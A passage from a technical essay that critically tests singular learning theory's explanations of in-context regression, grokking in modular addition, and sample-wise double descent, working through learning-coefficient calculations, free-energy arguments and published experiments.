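which has degree three, because each term multiplies one y by two x's. The specialised method contains nearly the same degree-three part, plus higher-degree parts that depend on the particular tasks in the set. A model on its way to the specialised method therefore resembles ridge halfway through. In one of their experiments, error on new tasks fell until about a million training samples and began to rise again after about ten million.

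When training with squared error changes only how fixed features are combined, the loss surface is a bowl, perhaps with some flat directions. It has no separate regions for ridge and the specialised method, so a Bayesian phase transition between them cannot occur. The general method still fades, so competition between regions is not necessary for this phenomenon, though it could be the cause in transformers.

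Turnbull and Simon also tested transformers, and their experiment is closer to an intervention than anything in the SLT study. They kept the number of tasks at 256 and changed only the shape of the set, chiefly its kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. With ordinary random tasks, the network generalised and then memorised. Reducing the excess kurtosis delayed memorising, and with no excess kurtosis the network generalised until training ended.

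Their theory had predicted this order, because in a symmetric set the first memorising term comes from excess kurtosis. The SLT account could match this order only if changing the kurtosis shrank the loss gap or raised the LLC of the specialised solution enough to delay the switch. An experimenter can calculate the loss gap directly for each set. Estimating the LLC is harder, because the network trained without excess kurtosis never reached the specialised solution. One way would be to train a network on ordinary tasks until it memorised them, gradually change the tasks until the set had no excess kurtosis, and then estimate the LLC.

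## Grokking in modular addition

A network that groks memorises its training examples before it finds a general method, whereas a transformer that learns in-context regression may find a general method before it memorises its tasks. Addition modulo p = 53 has 53², or 2,809, possible questions. A network trained on 40 per cent of them soon answers those 1,120 or so correctly but fails most of the others, and it learns to answer the rest only much later.

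SLT's proponents explain this as a type B transition. The memorising and generalising solutions both have almost no training loss, but the memorising one has a higher LLC, so switching to the generalising one lowers the network's complexity while barely changing its loss. In The Cognitive Revolution, Hoogland describes this as ending up in a broader basin with more degeneracy. This is intuitive because a lookup table must hold some weights in place for every stored answer, whereas a rule covers all the answers at once.

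A network can learn modular addition by treating numbers as angles, because adding modulo 53 is like moving a pointer round a dial with 53 marks. The identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y turns adding angles into multiplying their sines and cosines. Nanda and colleagues found this kind of trigonometry inside a small transformer in 2023. In *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, the first version of their basin-selection paper, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used a simpler network whose hidden units square their inputs. Squaring suits the task because (u + v)² contains the product 2uv.

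### Why the formula gives no delay

As with the autoencoder's phases, when two solutions have equal losses and equal constants (the prior and the other lower-order terms), the posterior gives more weight to the one with the lower LLC from the start. A Bayesian learner would therefore never spend time at the memorising solution, and there would be no grokking.

The constants could change this by favouring memorisation at first. To delay the switch until n = 1,120 with an LLC gap of 10, they would have to favour the memorising solution by about 70. The best-understood part of the constant comes from the prior, and under a standard normal prior it is half the sum of the squared weights. For this part alone to supply the 70, the generalising network's sum would have to be larger by 140. But in small networks that grok modular addition, the weights usually shrink as test performance improves,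 so this part usually favours the generalising solution too. The rest of the constant, which depends on the shape of the loss around each solution, would then have to outweigh both this part and the LLC gap.

In the interview, Murfet gives a different reason for the delay. He says a learner prefers the simpler solution if it can find it, and "eventually you will find it". That is plausible, but it attributes the delay to search. The free energy determines which solution is better, but explaining how long SGD takes to reach it requires something else.

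### Whether memorising is a phase

A more basic problem is that the memorising solution may not have an LLC at all. Cullen and colleagues define the LLC at a local minimum of the population loss, and in modular addition the population is the whole addition table. A network that has memorised 1,120 answers and guesses the rest has a low training loss but a high population loss. It is not at a local minimum of the population loss, because some small change to its weights would improve its answer to an unseen question without making its memorised answers worse. Strictly, the free energy formula does not cover the region around it.

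One could treat the training set as the entire population. The memorising solution is then a true minimum, and researchers in effect do this when they estimate an LLC from training data. But the λ/n formula would then describe the expected error on further draws from the same 1,120 questions, which both solutions answer correctly, so it would no longer be linked to test performance.

For their theorem about the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that the network fits the full dataset, including the questions outside the training set. But a network that answers every question correctly has not merely memorised its training set. The assumption is also hard to meet with the 1,024 hidden units in their main example. If the first layer stays at its random starting values, each output has 1,024 adjustable weights, which in general cannot exactly match the 2,809 answers in the full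 dataset, or even the 1,120 in the training set.

A real Bayesian switch from memorising to generalising is possible, but it is of a different kind. A learner might consider only two hypotheses about the table: either every entry is an independent random number from 0 to 52, or the entries follow the addition rule. The learner gives the rule a prior probability of only e^(−1000). Under the random hypothesis, each new answer has a probability of 1/53, which adds log 53, or about 4, to the free energy. Under the rule, it adds nothing. The rule therefore becomes the more probable hypothesis after about 250 answers.

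This switch comes from adding questions, and the rule is favoured because it predicts new answers better. In a grokking experiment, the questions stay the same while training continues. Cullen and colleagues also varied the number of questions, training networks on between 10 and 95 per cent of the table for six moduli p from 53 to 103. Networks went from never generalising to grokking at roughly 2.5 to 3 times p log p questions, or about 530 to 630 for p = 53. With enough questions, they generalised straight away. The p log p scaling comes from Yuandong Tian's analysis of how features emerge under gradient descent, so it is not a success for SLT. The results suggest that the amount of data determines whether a network can generalise, but leave open when it will.

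### What the estimates show

Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob made the first measurements of this kind in 2023. As Lakkapragada notes, they showed that the LLC estimate grows linearly with p for networks that generalise. If an experimenter instead fills the table with random entries that stay the same when a and b are swapped, there is no addition rule to find and networks can only memorise. Their LLC estimate grows roughly with the square of p, as the number of entries does. This agrees with the SLT account, but the comparison is between two different tasks, not two solutions to the same task.

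Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC during training for a network with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units. The estimate stayed high while the network memorised and fell as it began to generalise. It followed the test loss closely, even though the researchers computed it from the training data alone. They saw the same pattern with other values of p, widths and training settings.

This is better evidence than the rising LLC in Hoogland and colleagues' transformers. Most of that rise came from a fall in the network's own loss, which is one of the two terms in the estimator. A network about to grok already has almost no training loss, so if its LLC estimate falls, disturbed copies of the network must have lower training loss than before. The estimate therefore contains information that the training curve does not.

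The LLC may not be uniquely informative about the transition. Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, a measure of total curvature, and it diverged from the LLC only after test accuracy had levelled off. Ordinary curvature therefore follows the transition itself about as well as the LLC does. The sum of the squared weights also follows almost the same curve in this sort of network.

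These three quantities are related. In the squaring network, each output depends on the product of one output weight and two input weights, so the curvature of the loss grows as the fourth power of the size of the weights. If training reaches a solution that produces the same outputs with weights 10 per cent smaller, the curvature drops by about a third. With the sampler settings that Cullen and colleagues used (nβ = 30 and γ = 5), a direction whose curvature starts at 0.1 adds 0.19 to the LLC estimate before the change and 0.14 after it. Its contribution falls by a quarter even though the exact LLC stays the same.

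So the falling curve could mean that the network has become more degenerate, that its weights have shrunk, or both. Weight size probably doesn't fully explain grokking. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks*, found that networks can generalise far outside the zone of small weights that an earlier theory had proposed. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* adds that weight size is a poor measure of complexity, since a network whose weights are all 10 is no more complicated than one whose weights are all 1. To show that the LLC is a better measure, a researcher would need a case where it and weight size disagree during the transition. Cullen and colleagues also found that the LLC estimate correlated with test error in a transformer that learned modular arithmetic without grokking, so the correlation is not specific to grokking.

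### Checking the order of the two LLCs

Unlike most work on SLT and training, the paper by Cullen and colleagues gives exact formulas for the LLC of each solution. Readers can therefore use the numbers from the main experiment to calculate whether the memorising solution is the more complex one.

The network receives the two numbers as a list of 106 zeros and ones. Each of its K hidden units takes a weighted sum of this list and squares it, and 53 outputs combine the results. With K = 1,024, the first layer has 108,544 weights and the second has 54,272.

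For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues freeze the first layer at its random starting values. Only the second layer learns, which makes the problem an ordinary linear regression on fixed features. The LLC is

λ_mem = ½ · p · min(l, K),

where l is the number of independent features that the hidden units could produce. They do not calculate l exactly, but their bounds put λ_mem between about 2,783 and 27,136. For this task one can go further. Squares of the form (u_a + v_b)², with a free choice of u and v for every a and b, can be combined into any function on the table, so l is 2,809. This is more than K, and λ_mem is therefore 27,136, the top of the range. It is exactly half the number of weights in the second layer, as in a regular model.

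For the generalising solution, the formula is

λ_gen = ½ · K_eff · (3p − 1),

where K_eff, the effective width, counts the hidden units with output weights other than zero. If all 1,024 units are active, λ_gen is 80,896. That is about three times the memorising value, so the order is the reverse of what the account needs. The generalising solution comes out simpler only if fewer than 344 units are active, or about a third of them.

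Cullen and colleagues allow for inactive units, but their measurements don't show whether there are enough of them for the claimed order to hold. The final LLC estimate rose in proportion to the width of the network, even though networks of every width generalised. They conclude that wider networks are not just a small solution with spare units attached. One would expect the same proportional rise if a constant share of the units stayed active. The claimed order would hold if that share were a quarter, but not if it were a half.

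A larger problem is that the two formulas count different weights. The one for memorising leaves out all the first-layer weights, while the one for generalising includes them. If the first layer can change, more directions may affect the loss at the memorising solution, so its LLC could be well above 27,136. The generalising formula also doesn't depend on whether the solution generalises. It is half the number of weights attached to active units, minus half for each unit, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and quartering its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. A memorising solution that fitted the whole table and met the same technical conditions would get the same 80,896. The claimed order therefore depends on how many units each solution uses, which has to be measured because the theorems don't provide it.

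The value of 80,896 is also too high for modular addition. Its derivation assumes that the network's outputs determine every coefficient of its quadratic function, but with inputs made of zeros and ones they don't. On the whole table, the network produces 2,809 × 53 = 148,877 numbers, so by this way of counting at most that many independent directions can affect the loss, and half of that is about 74,400. The correction is too small to restore the order.

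A memorising solution could plausibly have a lower LLC than a generalising one. In a footnote, Lakkapragada describes a regression problem where this happened. The memorising model was a wide ReLU network, which had the lower LLC because it was so redundant, and the generalising model was a linear model built from sine waves. The two architectures were different, and Lakkapragada mentions the result only in passing, but it is a reason not to treat a low LLC as a sign that a network has found the rule.

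None of these values can be checked directly against the estimates. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 27,136 would mean that the disturbed copies' average loss was about 900 higher than the trained network's, but a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only ½. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as correct up to an unknown scale factor and test only how they grow. The estimates rose linearly with p and with the width, as the formula for λ_gen implies when K_eff is a fixed share of the width.

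With n = 1,120 training questions and λ = 27,136, the theory's formula λ/n gives an excess error of about 24, again far above the ½ that a network gets by ignoring the question. The formula holds when n is large compared with λ, but the full table has only 2,809 distinct questions. Even if the two LLCs were in the right order, the large-n formulas could not reliably show which solution the posterior prefers at this size.

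### Sample size and training time

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, presents grokking as a phase transition between basins. Cullen and colleagues write that as the sample size n grows, the preference for a lower LLC can trigger a sharp switch at a critical value of n. They then use the free energy to interpret a training run. In their account, the optimiser first reduces the loss. Once little loss remains, the geometry of the landscape matters more, and SGD drifts towards regions with a lower LLC. This version already lists the connection between the posterior and SGD as an open problem.

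The second version, from May, changes the title to refer to basin selection and states that it does not equate sample size with training time. This position is more defensible, but it no longer explains the delay, since the free energy then ranks the two solutions and has no bearing on how long the network stays at the first.

In their experiments, higher learning rates made grokking less severe and also lowered the peak of the LLC curve. They measured severity as the gap between training and test accuracy, averaged over every pass through the data, and counted only runs that reached 95 per cent test accuracy. In the first version of the paper, they tell a "clear narrative" in which large steps steer the network away from sharp valleys. In the second, they call this an "interpretive connection", not a derivation.

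Speed alone can explain part of the effect, without geometry. If a network took the same path twice as fast, it would spend half as many passes in the gap, and the severity would halve. The lower LLC peak suggests that the path changes as well. The network and the task are the same at every learning rate, so the available solutions and their exact LLCs are the same too. Since the delay still varies a great deal, the LLCs of the two solutions cannot determine it on their own.

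### An attempt to predict the delay

Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy predicts the delay between memorising and generalising. He trained 500 networks on 40 per cent of the addition table for p = 53, and 168 of them grokked. For each of these, he estimated the LLC before and after grokking, calculated the change in free energy, and compared it with the delay.

The hypothesis borrows from the Arrhenius equation, which chemists use for the speed of reactions. In his notation, i is the step at which the network has memorised, j is the step at which it has grokked, and

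r ∝ exp(β · ΔF), with r = j − i and ΔF = F_i − F_j.

The hypothesis is about a reaction rate, but r is a waiting time. The signs are also inconsistent. If grokking lowers the free energy, F_i − F_j is positive, but Lakkapragada states that ΔF is negative. In words, he says the wait grows exponentially with the size of the drop in free energy.

The fitted line had a negative slope and a low R², so the change in free energy accounted for little of the variation in the delays. Lakkapragada counts the slope as support for the hypothesis, but it cannot count for or against it until we know which sign he plotted. Under the printed definition, a negative slope means that networks with larger drops grokked sooner, which contradicts the formula. If he plotted F_j − F_i instead, larger drops went with longer waits, which agrees with his description in words.

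Two features of the data could also distort the fit. Lakkapragada left out the 332 runs that did not grok. If some of them would have grokked with more training, the longest delays are missing. Also, a drop in free energy may come from a drop in training loss rather than in the LLC. With n = 1,120, a fall of 0.01 in the training loss lowers the free energy by about 11, as much as a fall of 1.6 in the LLC would. A network that has reached perfect training accuracy can easily reduce its loss by that much just by becoming more confident in its answers.

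The basic problem is the analogy with chemistry, which also affects his inconclusive test on toy autoencoders. The speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the start and the finish, not on how much lower the finish is. Paper can lie on a desk for years even though burning it would release a lot of energy, because the reaction needs enough heat to start. In the simplest case, the waiting time is proportional to exp(B/T), where B is the height of the barrier and T is the temperature. Suppose two networks could each lower their free energy by 10, and T is 1. If one has a barrier of 2 and the other a barrier of 8, the second will wait about 400 times as long. The drop of 10 determines only how much more likely each network is to be at the new solution than the old one once it has had time to settle.

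For SGD, the noise from small batches would act as the temperature, and the barrier would be the hardest part of the network's path to the generalising solution. Lakkapragada leaves a method for estimating such barriers to future work. But there may be no barrier, because in high dimensions the network could instead move slowly along a nearly flat valley, whose length and slope would determine the delay.

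### What weight decay does

Researchers can change the delay between memorising and generalising simply by adjusting weight decay. Google's PAIR research group trained more than a thousand small networks on strings of ones and zeros in which some digits were irrelevant. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised. With more, they memorised and then generalised. With more still, training and test loss fell together, and with too much the networks learned nothing. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* likewise describes unregularised networks that stay at the memorising solution indefinitely.

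This matters for the SLT account because weight decay changes what counts as equal loss. Cullen and colleagues train their network to minimise

training loss + (η/2) · (sum of squared weights),

where η sets the strength of the decay. Plots of grokking usually show only the first term, which is flat during the delay. The second can still fall. If the generalising solution works with smaller weights, a network that moves towards it is simply going downhill on the quantity it was trained to minimise. The transition then looks like type B only because the plot leaves out the penalty.

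Weight decay also suggests a timescale. In its simplest form, it shrinks every weight at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, weights affected only by decay halve in about 690 steps. With a strength of 0.1, this takes about 6,900. In a real network, the training loss counteracts some of the shrinking. Still, this estimate relates a setting the experimenter controls to a number of steps, which the free energy formula cannot do. It also fits the finding in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) that weak regularisation can improve generalisation but makes training take longer. That paper also describes grokking under penalties that favour few connections or low-rank weights, so kinds of simplicity other than small weights can work too.

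Shrinking weights cannot explain every case either. In *Grokking as the transition from lazy to rich training dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) found grokking in a two-layer network trained without any regularisation, which they attribute to the network starting to learn features late. A defender of SLT could argue that degeneracy, rather than weight decay, pushes such networks towards a solution that generalises. Supporting this would require showing that, in a network trained without weight decay, the LLC falls during the transition and before test performance improves.

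### Is grokking a good test of the theory?

Murfet thinks grokking is not typical of how memorising and generalising interact. In his view, a network more often starts with a simple, high-loss solution and moves to a more complex one with lower loss, as in-context regression illustrates. If he is right, a poor account of grokking does limited damage to SLT as a theory of ordinary learning. It does more damage to the claim of unification, because grokking is the proponents' main example of a type B transition.

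Singular learning theory's account of grokking does not derive the delay in generalisation that gives the phenomenon its name. To explain the delay, it has to assume large constants that favour memorising, an assumption it did not need for in-context regression. No measurement yet supports this assumption, and the part of the constants that depends on the size of the weights appears to favour generalising instead.

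The account does better at ruling out possible results. The LLC estimate fell in run after run as networks began to generalise. If it had risen or stayed level, the account's proponents would have had to give up the account or blame the estimator. The ranking also rules out a network that generalises and then permanently returns to memorising, with the same training loss and no change in its settings. These predictions are testable, but much the same ones follow from any theory in which training favours small weights or low curvature.

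The results on grokking and regression lend each other little support. Although the LLC falls as a network groks, we cannot assume that a falling LLC means better generalisation in other networks. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, the LLC fell while the model was getting worse on unusually large inputs. The LLCs measured in regression also do not help predict how long a network will take to grok.

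Researchers have changed the grokking delay by varying weight decay, the learning rate and the amount of data, but not by changing the LLC while holding those fixed. An experimenter could try this with the squaring network by preparing several networks that all answer the whole table correctly but use different numbers of hidden units. They would then continue training with small batches and no weight decay, rescaling the weights after each step to keep their total size constant. If degeneracy itself attracts SGD, the networks should gradually drop units and their LLCs should fall. If the networks don't change, something else probably pushes them towards the simpler solution in ordinary grokking experiments.

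## Double descent as the training sample grows

SLT should apply better to sample-wise double descent, which is plotted against the number of training examples, n, than to grokking, which is plotted against training time.

### When more data makes a network worse

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared transformers trained to translate German into English on 4,000 or 18,000 sentence pairs. The larger set usually gave a lower test loss, but at some network sizes it gave a higher one. The effect was milder in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with 10 or 20 per cent of the labels wrong. Over a range of widths, doubling or even quadrupling the training set did not reduce these networks' test error.

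To predict where this happens, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. This number grows with the size of the network and the length of training, and shrinks when the labels are noisy. They hypothesized that more data can hurt when n is close to it. They offer an intuition for this, but call the mechanism in deep networks an open question. With fewer examples, many settings of the network's parameters fit them all, and SGD finds one that also predicts well. Near the threshold, effectively only one setting fits, and making it fit noisy labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. They had not seen more data hurt a network whose training was stopped at the best moment.

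The observation is older than deep learning. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) traces studies of learning curves in which test error rises with more data to at least 1979, and credits LeCun and colleagues with analyzing the sample-wise effect in linear regression in 1991.

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports the effect in a larger version of the toy autoencoder that Chen and colleagues later studied. The model is singular, which makes it a natural place to test the theory. It compresses 10,000 input features, nearly all of them zero in any one example, into two dimensions. When the training set was small, the network arranged the training examples as the corners of a polygon. With several thousand examples, it arranged five of the features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Between these sizes,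 the arrangement was messy and the average test loss rose and then fell, although the data contained no label noise.

Two outside researchers repeated the experiment, and both found the bump. *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, by Marius Hobbhahn, reports it with a tenth as many inputs. Adam Jermyn's test losses reached 5,000, while the original ones peaked at about 1.01. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference, so the bump's existence is better established than its size.

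### What Murfet proposed

Murfet discusses double descent briefly in The Cognitive Revolution. He thinks SLT researchers haven't tried to study it partly because, from their mathematical perspective, "it just does not look that mysterious" that models with many parameters can generalise well. This gives a reason to expect the second descent as models get larger, but it doesn't explain why error should rise first or why adding training examples should ever increase it.

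He also suggests that the generalisation curves on either side of a phase transition could give a picture "somewhat like the double descent curve", but he says he doesn't know whether there is an explanation there.

Nobody appears to have worked out the suggestion since. Lakkapragada's experiments cover grokking, toy autoencoders and the scaling of the LLC, but not double descent. In November 2026, Cheng and Spiegel's *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* listed SLT among several frameworks that nobody has shown to explain double descent directly in full generality.

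Physicists describe double descent as a phase transition, but in a different sense from singular learning theory's. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, treat the interpolation threshold as a critical point where the variance of the fitted model diverges. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) interprets linear regression trained with SGD in a similar way, with the ratio of parameters to examples playing the role of temperature in a superconductor. Neither account involves two regions of parameter space that compete for posterior probability.

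### The curve that the theory gives

The shape of the Bayesian learning curve follows from two facts. One is the link between free energy and prediction error:

expected loss after n examples = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ].

The other is that the total free energy of a parameter space with several phases is roughly the lowest free energy of any single phase. Watanabe shows that with K phases, the two values differ by at most log K.

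To leading order, each phase has free energy nL + λ log n. Its slope, L + λ/n, falls as n grows, so the curve is concave. The minimum of several concave curves is also concave, because wherever two of them cross, the one that is lower afterwards has the smaller slope. The exact combination, which blends the phases smoothly near a crossing, is concave too. The free energy added by each new example therefore never increases, and neither does the expected loss.

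One phase can overtake another only if its free energy grows more slowly as data is added. That rate of growth is the phase's prediction error, so the posterior can only move to a phase that already predicts better.

Suppose a simple phase has L = 0.10 and λ = 2, and a complex phase has L = 0 and λ = 10. Ignoring the constants, the two free energies are equal when 0.10n = 8 log n, which gives n ≈ 497. The prediction errors are equal when 0.10 = 8/n, which gives n = 80.

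| Examples n | Error in the simple phase | Error in the complex phase | Error of the full posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 80 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 200 | 0.110 | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| 400 | 0.105 | 0.025 | 0.105 |
| 600 | 0.103 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 2,000 | 0.101 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The error falls, levels off just above 0.10 without rising to a peak, then drops sharply between about 470 and 525 examples and keeps falling. The pentagon-to-hexagon switch in Chen and colleagues' autoencoder should produce the same pattern. At 601 examples, L + λ/n is about 0.080 for the pentagon and 0.062 for the hexagon.

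Between 80 and 497 examples, the posterior stays in the simple phase even though the complex phase would predict better, as Watanabe warned could happen. At n = 300, the complex phase would have less than a third of the simple phase's error. The delay prolongs the plateau without raising the error, which keeps falling slowly in the simple phase.

A peak in the error would require a learner that switches phases too early. If it left the simple phase at n = 40, its error would jump from 0.15 to 0.25 and then fall again, which looks like double descent. Murfet may have had this in mind, but a learner that follows Bayes' rule switches late, so it would not produce this peak.

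### Small samples and unlucky ones

The argument from concavity concerns averages over many possible datasets, and a single dataset can behave differently. In the simplest Gaussian case, where the two phases' losses differ by 0.10 on average, the difference on one example has a standard deviation of about 0.45. Over 497 examples, the total difference typically deviates from its expected value by about 10, enough to move the switch by some 120 examples in either direction. A few misleading examples near the switch could return the posterior to the simple phase and raise the error from 0.02 to 0.10. Such fluctuations can't fully explain the observed effect, because any rise in error they cause would disappear when averaged over datasets. Nakkiran and colleagues averaged some of their CIFAR-10 results over five random subsets of the data, and quadrupling the data still did not help at some widths.

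The terms that the leading-order formula omits could also matter. One of them, −(m − 1) log log n, is convex in n. For the model y = abx with no true dependence on x, where λ = 1/2 and m = 2, including this term makes the calculated error rise until n is about 15. But it also makes the excess error negative for n = 2 to 7, which is impossible, so the formula doesn't hold for samples that small. At larger n, the remaining terms could cause slight rises from one training example to the next, but not a large bump within one phase, because their effect on the error shrinks faster than 1/n.

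The more serious difficulty is that real peaks occur where n is not large compared with λ. In ordinary linear regression with d inputs, λ = d/2 and the peak comes near n = d, so the supposedly small correction λ/n is about 1/2. A formula for large n can't rule out a peak at that point.

A different argument shows that a learner's average log loss can't rise as the sample grows, provided that the true parameters are drawn from the learner's prior and the learner predicts by averaging over its posterior. Under these conditions, no other method has a lower average log loss. Given one more example, the learner could ignore it and predict as well as before. Its actual predictions are at least as good on average, so its average loss can't go up. Equivalently, the expected loss is the entropy of the next example given the earlier ones, and conditioning on more information never increases entropy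 on average.

This result holds for every n, for both regular and singular models. It doesn't involve the learning coefficient, so the strongest reason to expect no peak in a Bayesian learning curve doesn't depend on algebraic geometry.

### Wrong priors and overconfident learners

The result holds on average over the prior, and it can fail for a particular truth to which the prior assigns low probability. Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner gives that only a 1 per cent probability. The learner gives 49.5 per cent to the coin landing heads nine times in ten, and the same to it landing tails nine times in ten.

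Before the first toss, the two biases cancel out, so the learner predicts heads with probability 1/2, which is exactly right, and its expected log loss is 0.69. After one toss, it predicts the same face again with probability 0.82, and its expected loss rises to 0.95. The loss is about 1.01 after five tosses and falls to 0.76 after 20, as evidence that the coin is fair accumulates. If the coin were drawn from the prior instead, it would usually be biased, and the first toss would reduce the average loss from 0.69 to 0.48.

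A posterior can also weight the data too heavily. Watanabe's formulas cover posteriors in which the likelihood is raised to some power. In regression with Gaussian noise, a power of 10 is equivalent to assuming a noise variance one tenth of the true value. The complexity term in the free energy is then divided by 10, while the loss term stays the same. In the two-phase example, the switch moves from 497 training examples to about 26. If the error within each phase stays the same, the total error jumps from 0.18 to 0.38 at the switch before it falls again.

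This is the closest the theory's own formulas come to double descent. They permit it because the growth in free energy equals the prediction error only when the power is 1, so concavity no longer prevents an overconfident learner's error from rising. The calculation is only suggestive, because 26 examples are too few for the large-n formula when λ = 10. The constants also matter more for an overconfident learner, because a complex phase can fit the noise in the sample, which might put the learner in that phase from the start.

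Training that only minimises the loss is the extreme case of this overconfidence, because it keeps the best-fitting parameters it finds and gives no weight to others that fit almost as well.

### Averaging removes the peak

Cheng and Spiegel tested whether the peak depends on using a single fitted network. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with SGD. They also approximated Bayesian predictions by averaging the predicted probabilities of 80 samples from eight runs of a version of SGD with added random noise and a Gaussian prior. When 20 per cent of the labels were random, the test loss of single SGD networks had a clear peak as width increased, but the test loss of the averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

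The contrast was greatest when all the labels were random. The best possible prediction is then a probability of 1/10 for each of the ten classes, which gives a loss of log 10, or 2.303. At the peak, a width of 14, the averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303, while single SGD networks had a mean loss of 8.659. A network that always gave the right answer a probability of about 1 in 5,800 would have the same loss as the single networks' mean.

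SLT explains the Bayesian figure well. If the last layer's weights and biases are all zero, the network gives every class a probability of 1/10, whatever its other parameters are. At width 14 that layer has 1,130 of the network's roughly 76,000 parameters, so λ is at most 565 and the excess loss λ/n should be at most about 0.011. A regular model with 76,000 parameters would have an excess of 0.76. The measured excess was close to zero, which is consistent with the singular bound but not with the regular prediction.

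The same calculation does not explain the 8.659 that produces the peak. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. In this experiment, the difference between the predictions of the two kinds of learner accounts for most of the double descent.

Cheng and Spiegel varied the width of the network rather than the number of training examples. Their SGD runs used no weight decay, while their Bayesian runs had a prior, so two things changed at once. Averaging ordinary SGD networks shrank the peak, but with random labels it remained even after they averaged 16 networks. This suggests that averaging partly explains the Bayesian result and that the prior or the added noise explains the rest. They also can't be sure that their sampler reached the true posterior, although longer runs and smaller steps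 changed the loss by less than 0.02.

Regularisation alone can prevent double descent in simple cases. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* proves that in certain linear regression problems, where the inputs vary equally in every direction, choosing the best ridge penalty for each sample size ensures that test error never rises with more data. Ridge regression gives the same predictions as Bayesian linear regression with a Gaussian prior, and the penalty reflects the noise level that the Bayesian model assumes. Choosing the best penalty therefore corrects the overconfidence that comes from assuming too little noise.

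### A Bayesian double descent over model size

Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, argue that double descent has a natural Bayesian interpretation. They vary the size of the model and hold the number of examples fixed, so their argument only seems to contradict the above. They define Bayesian double descent as a second fall in expected error once the model has more parameters than there are examples. They attribute this fall to the prior on the parameters, which acts as regularisation when the data can't determine every parameter.

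The paper's example fits polynomials to 20 noisy points from the curve sin(5x). Test error is lowest at about degree 5, peaks around degree 20, where the polynomial can pass through every point, and is lower again beyond degree 30. Although the paper is about Bayesian methods, this example uses ordinary least squares, with the smallest possible coefficients when several polynomials fit perfectly. A Bayesian with a Gaussian prior would make the same predictions only if they assumed the data had no noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the peak again occurs with a learner that is overconfident about the data.

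Their definition also rules out double descent as the sample grows. It measures the squared error of the posterior mean, averaged over parameters drawn from the model's own prior. The posterior mean minimizes this average error, and an extra example cannot raise the minimum because the learner could ignore it. The error they define can therefore fall again as the model grows, but for a model of fixed size it can never rise as the sample grows.

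Polson and Sokolov add that the Bayesian information criterion is a poor approximation when there are more parameters than examples. SLT's version of the criterion also needs a large sample, so it doesn't fix the problem in the regime where the second descent happens.

### Where this leaves the SLT account

The peak does not follow from free energy, so the account fails the test of derivation. Adding the premise that SGD is overconfident could help, but the explanation of in-context regression did not need that premise, and grokking needed a different one, about constants that favour memorising. The added premises therefore differ from case to case, which is the problem Friedman illustrated with a law made by joining separate laws together.

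When the labels had no noise, Nakkiran and colleagues often saw a plateau rather than a peak. Their plateaus resemble the theory's only superficially, though a defender might cite them in place of a peak. They occur where the network can only just fit its data, so longer training should move them to larger samples. In the theory, the plateau ends where two free energies cross, and the length of training isn't part of that calculation.

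The account does better at ruling out possible results. Suppose the phases' losses and learning coefficients are known, and the sample size is one where the formulas hold. A large bump in the average error of a well-sampled posterior would then be strong evidence against the theory. Observations of SGD don't test the theory in this way, because SGD is a different kind of learner.

Jermyn came close to an intervention when he extended the autoencoder experiment by varying how often each input was active. He found that networks learned general features once each feature had occurred about ten times in the training set, so rarer features needed larger datasets. Changing the weight decay made no difference. The formula for the critical sample size would predict the need for larger datasets if rarer features contributed less to the loss. But Henighan and colleagues rescaled every example to the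 same length, which makes a rare feature larger when it does occur. Its average share of the squared input stays at 1/10,000, so to leading order the critical sample size should not change. This calculation is rough, and the formula may not apply at all, because the memorising solution changes with every new example and so has no fixed L and λ to compare.

Mutual support would require the learning coefficient, λ, to help predict where the peak occurs. In linear regression it does, because the peak near n = d is also near n = 2λ. If singular networks followed the same rule, the peak could be predicted from a local learning coefficient (LLC). With Cheng and Spiegel's random labels, λ is at most 565 for the best solution at width 14, so the rule would put the peak at 1,130 examples or fewer, but the network was at its peak with 50,000.

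## Linear models that show grokking and double descent without singularities

The rule that the double descent peak falls near n = 2λ holds in linear regression, where λ is half the number of inputs. Linear regression is also a useful control for SLT's claims because it has none of the singularities that set the theory apart from classical statistics. If it still shows grokking and double descent, singularities aren't necessary for either.

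### Why linear regression is regular

Linear regression models y as w·x plus noise, where w is a list of d coefficients. If the inputs have mean zero and the noise has variance σ², the model's Fisher information matrix is Σ/σ², where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Σ has full rank as long as no input feature is a linear combination of the others. Any change to the coefficients then changes some predictions, so the model is regular.

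The Fisher matrix does not depend on w, and the population loss is convex with a single minimum. λ is d/2 whatever the true coefficients are, as Lau and colleagues note for regular models in general. No solution is simpler than another in the theory's sense, and the posterior has no second phase to move to. Furman and Lau call the machinery of SLT "mostly unnecessary" for regular models.

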